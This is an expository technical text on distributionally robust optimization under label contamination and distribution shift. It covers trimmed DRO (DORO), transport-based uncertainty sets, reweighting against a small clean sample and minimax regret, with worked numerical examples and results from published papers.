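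Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, separate the two cases by when the data go wrong. Contamination happens before the learner picks a model, so the learner can try to undo it. Distribution shift happens afterwards, so the learner has to prepare for it. With R(h, Q) as the risk of model h on distribution Q, the two problems are

robust statistics: min over h, min over Q near the data, of R(h, Q)

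DRO: min over h, max over Q near the data, of R(h, Q)

A dataset can have both problems, and one can combine the two approaches because the problems occur at different stages. The learner first looks for a plausible clean distribution P′ near the data, and the adversary then picks the worst distribution Q near P′.

How well the first step can work depends on the kind of contamination. In the model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the training distribution is

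P_train = (1 − ε)P + εN

where P is the clean distribution and N can be anything. Flipping a random 4% of the labels fits this model with ε = 0.04. In a stronger model, an opponent inspects the clean sample and then replaces any fraction ε of it. With ε = 0.012, this opponent could replace every waterbird on land in the Waterbirds training set, and no method could then learn about that group from the training data.

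### Minimising over the ball

Replacing the maximum in DRO with a minimum reverses the weights derived earlier. For KL, the best weights are proportional to exp(−ℓ_i/λ), so an example's weight never rises as its loss rises. With the logarithmic loss and λ = 1, the weight is proportional to the probability the model gives the recorded label.

In the thousand-example dataset, the label errors and the minority each have 4% of the total weight in ordinary training. Under this optimistic reweighting, the errors have 0.2% and the minority has 1.1%. The reweighting removes almost all of the errors' weight, but also nearly three quarters of the minority's.

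Some classical estimators turn out to be optimistic reweighting. Blanchet and colleagues describe a 2023 result about estimating the centre θ of n numbers x_i by minimising

Σ ω_i (θ − x_i)²

over both θ and the weights ω_i, which must be positive and satisfy Σ 1/ω_i = n². For a fixed θ, the best weights are inversely proportional to the distances |θ − x_i|. Substituting them turns the sum into the square of the average distance, and the θ with the smallest average distance is the median. (These weights don't have to average 1, unlike the ones in DRO.)

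Blanchet and colleagues also cite work showing that optimistic decisions can sometimes beat ordinary training on new data, while DRO has no such guarantee. But the optimistic problem is harder to optimise, because the minimum over weightings usually makes the objective non-convex. Training can then end with a group ignored partly because it was ignored at the start.

### Trimming before reweighting

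DORO, the method that Zhai and colleagues propose, combines an optimistic step with a pessimistic one. Its objective is

min over P′ of [worst-case risk in the ball around P′], where P_train = (1 − ε)P′ + εN for some N

The condition on P′ caps each example's weight at 1/(1 − ε) times its normal weight. CVaR at level 1 − ε has the same cap, but here the cap applies to a minimisation, so the best choice is to leave out the fraction ε of the data with the highest losses and weight the rest equally. The adversary then reweights what remains.

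Each training step works on a small batch:

1. The program computes the losses and sorts them.
2. It leaves out the fraction ε with the highest losses.
3. It computes the CVaR or chi-square risk of the rest and adjusts the model to lower it.

The program makes a new selection at every step, so it doesn't discard any example permanently, and the method also works when data arrive in a stream.

In the thousand-example dataset, the choice of ε greatly affects the weights. The table gives the shares of the total weight when CVaR at 0.04 is applied after the trimming. In the last row, the minority's loss is 3.5 instead of 1.5.

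| Fraction trimmed | Label errors | Minority | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| 0.04 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.06 | 0% | 53% | 47% |
| 0.08 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.04, minority loss 3.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With ε = 0.04, trimming removes exactly the 40 label errors, and CVaR works as intended. Chi-square also improves, with the minority's share of the weight rising from 11% to 20% at ρ = 0.5. With ε = 0.08, trimming also removes the minority, and all the weight goes to hard majority examples.

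The outcome in the last row is worse than having no remedy. If the minority has the higher loss, CVaR alone would give it all the weight, but trimming removes the minority and gives the weight to the label errors. This can easily happen early in training, when a model relies heavily on the background. The mistake can also last, because an example that the program leaves out has no influence on that step. Its loss therefore tends to stay high, and the program may leave it out again at the next step.

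### What the theory guarantees

Zhai and colleagues compare the trained model's worst-case risk on the clean distribution with the lowest achievable one. The gap depends on ε and on how heavy the tail of the clean losses is. If the average of ℓ^(2k) is at most σ^(2k), the gap is of order

σ · ε^(1 − 1/(2k)) for CVaR

σ · ε^(1/2 − 1/(2k)) for chi-square, if k > 1

They also prove lower bounds of the same order, so in general no learner that sees only the contaminated distribution can do better. The table shows how much the bound shrinks when the share of outliers falls to a sixteenth.

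| Bounded average | CVaR rate | Improvement | Chi-square rate | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ² | ε^(1/2) | 4 times | no bound | – |
| ℓ⁴ | ε^(3/4) | 8 times | ε^(1/4) | 2 times |
| ℓ⁸ | ε^(7/8) | 11 times | ε^(3/8) | 2.8 times |

A rough calculation explains these rates. Suppose a fraction ε of the clean data has a real loss of L. The learner can't tell these examples from contamination, so it may be wrong about whether they matter. The limit on the average of ℓ^(2k) allows L to be as large as σ · ε^(−1/(2k)). CVaR can give these examples a total weight of ε/α, which raises the risk by as much as εL/α. Chi-square can give them a weight of about √(2ρε), which is much more than ε/α when ε is small, and this raises the risk by about √(2ρε) · L. Substituting the largest L gives the two rates.

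These bounds don't depend on the number of training examples, so more data can't remove this part of the error, just as it couldn't remove the excess risk in the earlier gull example.

Another theorem covers the worst group directly. If the group has a share α of the clean data and the average squared loss there is at most σ², its risk is at most the larger of

3 · (trimmed CVaR) and (3σ/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε))

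This bound is weak for small groups. The group's average squared loss can't exceed σ²/α, so its risk is at most σ/√α even without special training. The theorem's second term is below that limit only when ε/(1 − ε) is below α/9. For a 4% minority, this means contamination must be under about 0.44% of the data. The theorem gives no useful bound in the problem case, where label errors are as common as minority examples.

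Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, also object that the guarantees describe the exact minimiser of the trimmed objective, but nobody has shown that the training procedure finds it or comes close. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that finding it is generally difficult for neural networks.

### What trimming did for accuracy

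The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. The table gives accuracies from Zhai and colleagues, who used group labels to choose the settings and the training epoch.

| Training | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, worst group | COMPAS, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 53.9% | 64.6% | 68.8% |
| CVaR | 82.8% | 66.4% | 63.9% | 68.2% |
| CVaR with trimming | 92.9% | 72.2% | 68.0% | 69.1% |
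| Chi-square | 83.9% | 67.8% | 65.6% | 67.3% |
| Chi-square with trimming | 82.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% | 69.2% |

On CelebA, trimming raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy by almost 6 points and recovered most of the average accuracy that CVaR had lost. Trimming raised chi-square's worst-group accuracy by only 0.6 points, well within the confidence intervals, and lowered its average accuracy by 1.7 points. The paper's text nevertheless describes consistent gains on both measures.

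The slower theoretical rate for chi-square would fit this difference, but chi-square gained more than CVaR on COMPAS, so the rate does not fully explain it. Some of the improvement may also come from having one more setting to tune.

Trimming also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of CVaR's average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 to 4.0 percentage points, and chi-square's fell from 8.9 to 1.6. Worst-group accuracy still varied by 13 to 17 points, compared with 8.6 under ordinary training.

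With α fixed at 0.2, both methods reached their best worst-group accuracy on CelebA at ε = 0.005. Zhai and colleagues guess the dataset's noise level from this result, but a higher noise level could produce the same optimum. Blond men make up 0.85% of the images, so if they had the highest losses, trimming 0.5% of the data could remove 59% of them. The best ε therefore balances the errors removed against the minority examples lost, and could be well below the true error rate.

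This also shows a tension with the theory, in which ε should be at least as large as the true share of outliers. On a dataset with 5% label errors, that would mean trimming 5% of the data at every step, which is several times the size of a small minority group and so enough to remove all of it.

### Uncertainty sets based on transport

Trimming requires an estimate of the share of errors. Other methods require different knowledge:

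| Method | What one must know or supply |
|---|---|
| Outlier-robust transport set | the share of outliers, a radius, and a meaningful distance between examples |
| Unbalanced-transport set | prior knowledge about which data are likely to be contaminated |
| Robust gradient estimates | the share of outliers, the spread of the clean features, and roughly how far the solution lies from the starting point |
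| Matching to a reference sample | a small sample with correct labels and known groups |

The first three methods use the Wasserstein distance or a related distance. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Under this distance, the adversary can change an image's features slightly, which no f-divergence allows.

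An outlier-robust version ignores a fraction ε of the probability when it measures the distance. Li and colleagues prove that this can increase the influence of label errors instead of reducing it. As the allowed movement shrinks to zero, the method approaches a variant of CVaR that leaves out the examples with the lowest losses. In the thousand-example dataset with ε = 0.04, this variant would leave out 40 easy examples and keep every label error, raising the errors' share of the weight from 4% to 4.2%.

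Li and colleagues argue that such a set really describes outliers in the data the model will meet in use, and they criticise unbalanced-transport sets on similar grounds. The unbalanced-transport method subtracts a penalty to discount suspicious data. The paper proposing it reports better results than standard Wasserstein DRO but gives no bound on the estimation error.

Their own method treats contamination and shift separately, so it has to pass two checks. Without any shift, it should reduce to ordinary robust learning, and without outliers, it should reduce to ordinary DRO. They consider linear models whose loss is convex and has a slope of at most ζ, and an adversary that can move features but not labels. In that case, the worst-case risk within a radius ρ is

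average loss + ρζ · ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ measures the size of the model's coefficients. The adversary has disappeared, and what remains is ordinary training with a penalty on large coefficients.

Training then requires multiplying each example's features by a bounded number that depends on its loss, and averaging the results. The program replaces the plain average with a robust estimate that filters out points that would shift it too much. If a fraction ε of the data is replaced arbitrarily, the final error is of order σζ‖w*‖√ε, where σ bounds the spread of the clean features and w* is the best model. Reducing ε by a factor of four halves this bound. The required sample size is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by ε.

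A mislabelled gull may have normal features, so the filter may not remove it. The bound still holds because one such example can change the average by only a limited amount.

The formula gives each clean example the same weight in the average loss, so a minority that makes up 4% of the data keeps 4% of the weight at any radius. The method provably protects against small changes to the features, even when some of the data is bad, but it doesn't protect against a shift in the proportions of the groups.

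### Matching to a small clean sample

Jo and colleagues' 2026 method does address group proportions, and it doesn't use losses. It uses its small, clean validation set in three steps.

1. It builds a reference distribution from the validation images, with most of the weight on the minority groups.
2. It computes the cheapest way to transport the training distribution to the reference, measuring distance in the features of a pretrained network and allowing transport only between images with the same recorded label.
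3. It gives each training image a number f_i, the rate at which the transport cost rises when that image receives more weight.

An image that resembles the reference has a low f_i. The final weights are proportional to exp(−f_i/τ), where τ controls how unequal they are. If one image's f_i exceeds another's by 2.3τ, it receives a tenth of the weight. Training then runs once with these weights fixed. The formula has the same form as the KL adversary's but does not include the loss.

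The benefit is clearest when label errors occur only within the minority. Suppose half of the 56 waterbirds on land are mislabelled "landbird". These 28 errors make up 0.6% of the training set. A model that relies on the background has low losses on them and high losses on the 28 correctly labelled images. Trimming the 0.6% of examples with the highest losses would therefore remove the correct examples and keep the errors.

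Transport can avoid this. The mislabelled images show waterbirds on land but are labelled as landbirds. The reference landbirds mostly appear on water, so the mislabelled images differ from most of them in both bird and background. The correctly labelled images of waterbirds on land match the reference images of waterbirds on land.

A gull on the ocean with the label "landbird" is a harder test. Its background matches the reference landbirds on water, so it could receive a large weight if the features mainly describe backgrounds. The high accuracy under 30% random noise reported earlier suggests that the features contained enough information about the birds, but this may not hold for images unlike the network's pretraining images.

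### Subtracting the best achievable risk

The methods so far try to identify individual bad examples. Regret minimisation instead uses the excess risk defined earlier as a training objective:

min over h, max over P, of [R(h, P) − min over h′ of R(h′, P)]

The expression in brackets is the model's regret on P. Noise that no model can predict raises both terms equally, so it does not increase the regret that the adversary maximizes.

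*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example in which a learner must choose a single estimate, either 0.3 or 0.6, for two distributions under squared error. The first distribution always produces 0.1, and the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Estimate | Risk, constant | Risk, coin | Worst risk | Worst regret |
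|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO chooses 0.6 because it has the lower worst risk. But most of the coin's risk is unavoidable, since even the estimate 0.5 has a risk of 0.25. The lowest risk either choice achieves is 0.04 on the constant and 0.26 on the coin. If we subtract these from the corresponding risks before comparing the worst cases, 0.3 is the better choice.

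The effect remains if the learner can choose any number instead of one of two estimates. DRO then gives 0.5, ignoring the constant distribution, where the regret is 0.16. Minimising the worst regret gives 0.3, with a regret of 0.04 on both distributions.

The same problem can arise with reward models, which are trained on people's comparisons to score a language model's answers. Suppose people agree on the better answer 95% of the time for factual questions but only 60% of the time for poems. With the logarithmic loss, the lowest possible risks are about 0.20 and 0.67. If the current model's risks are 0.50 and 0.68, DRO concentrates on the poems because their risk is higher, even though it can fall by only about 0.01. Regret minimisation instead concentrates on the factual questions, where the risk can fall by about 0.30.

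The worst regret of the model trained on n examples exceeds the lowest achievable by an amount of order B/√n, where B is the largest weight that any allowed distribution gives an example. For squared loss and a convex set of models, the excess falls to order B/n. A 4% minority requires B = 25, so small groups still need much more data.

Regret is not always the better criterion. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, model A has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, and model B has risks of 0.51 and 0.4. Most people would choose B, and so does DRO. Regret minimisation would also choose B if these were the only two models, but adding a third model with risks of 0 and 1 changes its choice to A, even though nobody would use the third model. The regrets are then 0.5 and 0.5 for A, and 0.51 and 0 for B, so A has the smaller maximum regret.

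Regret only discounts noise that the adversary can't isolate, which is a more serious limitation for label errors. In the earlier example of identical gulls, CVaR at 0.04 lets the adversary put all the weight on wrong labels. The lowest possible risk under that weighting is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing, and minimising the worst regret gives the same useless coin toss as CVaR. Regret can help with known groups or with an adversary that sees only the inputs, because wrong labels then stay mixed with correct ones.

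### Estimating the baseline

The best achievable risk is unknown, so it must be estimated. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm solves a full training problem at every iteration, which is too slow for large datasets. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, instead train one extra model for each distribution. The simplest version of their method trains these models first, measures their risks on fresh samples, and then trains the main model with those risks subtracted.

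Another version trains all the models side by side, so a usable solution is available at any time. With m distributions and convex risks, the error after t rounds is of order √((log m)/t), up to logarithmic factors in t. This is nearly the best possible rate, so in theory estimating the baselines adds little to the amount of data needed.

Small groups make this harder in practice. A large network trained only on the 56 waterbirds on land could memorise them all, including any wrong labels. If one measured the baseline on the training images, it would be close to zero, and regret minimisation would turn back into DRO. On new images, that network would probably do badly, because 56 examples are too few to learn from. The baseline would then be too high, and the group would appear to have less room for improvement than it really has. (With a standard deviation of 1 in the losses, 56 fresh images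 would also measure the risk only to within a standard error of 0.13.)

Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, show how much depends on these baselines. They study the general problem

min over h, max over P, of [R(h, P) − r_P]

where each r_P is a calibration constant. Setting them all to zero gives DRO, and setting each one to the best achievable risk gives regret minimisation. Under mild conditions, any local minimum of this problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training on some mixture of the distributions. The constants help to determine which mixture.

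Conversely, any model that is a local minimum of the average loss on a mixture is also a local minimum of the calibrated problem when each r_P is set to that model's own risk on P. A small change that made the largest difference between risk and r_P negative would lower the risk on every distribution at once. The average loss would then fall too, which contradicts the assumption that the model is a local minimum of that loss.

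An ordinary Waterbirds model with high loss on waterbirds on land can therefore be "distributionally robust" if one chooses the constants to allow for that loss. Słowik and Bottou conclude that DRO shifts the difficulty to choosing these constants, which determine which losses are acceptable.

Such constants are useful when, for example, one group's images come from a faulty camera, because plain DRO may lose a lot of accuracy on other groups for a tiny gain on that one. But a high baseline can also mean that the group has too little data or that the model is unsuitable, and subtracting it hides those problems too. Constants can also favour small groups. A version of Group DRO by Sagawa and colleagues adds to each group's measured risk an amount that shrinks as the group gets larger, to allow for the uncertainty of a small sample.

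Słowik and Bottou therefore recommend first training a separate model for each group and deciding whether the results are acceptable. If they are not, they recommend collecting better data or changing the model before using DRO. If they are, the separate models' risks can serve as the constants for a single model. They also recommend a trial deployment in which people inspect the examples with the lowest accuracy to find groups missing from the original list. People could also find and correct wrong labels during this inspection, instead of using the loss to guess which examples to discount.
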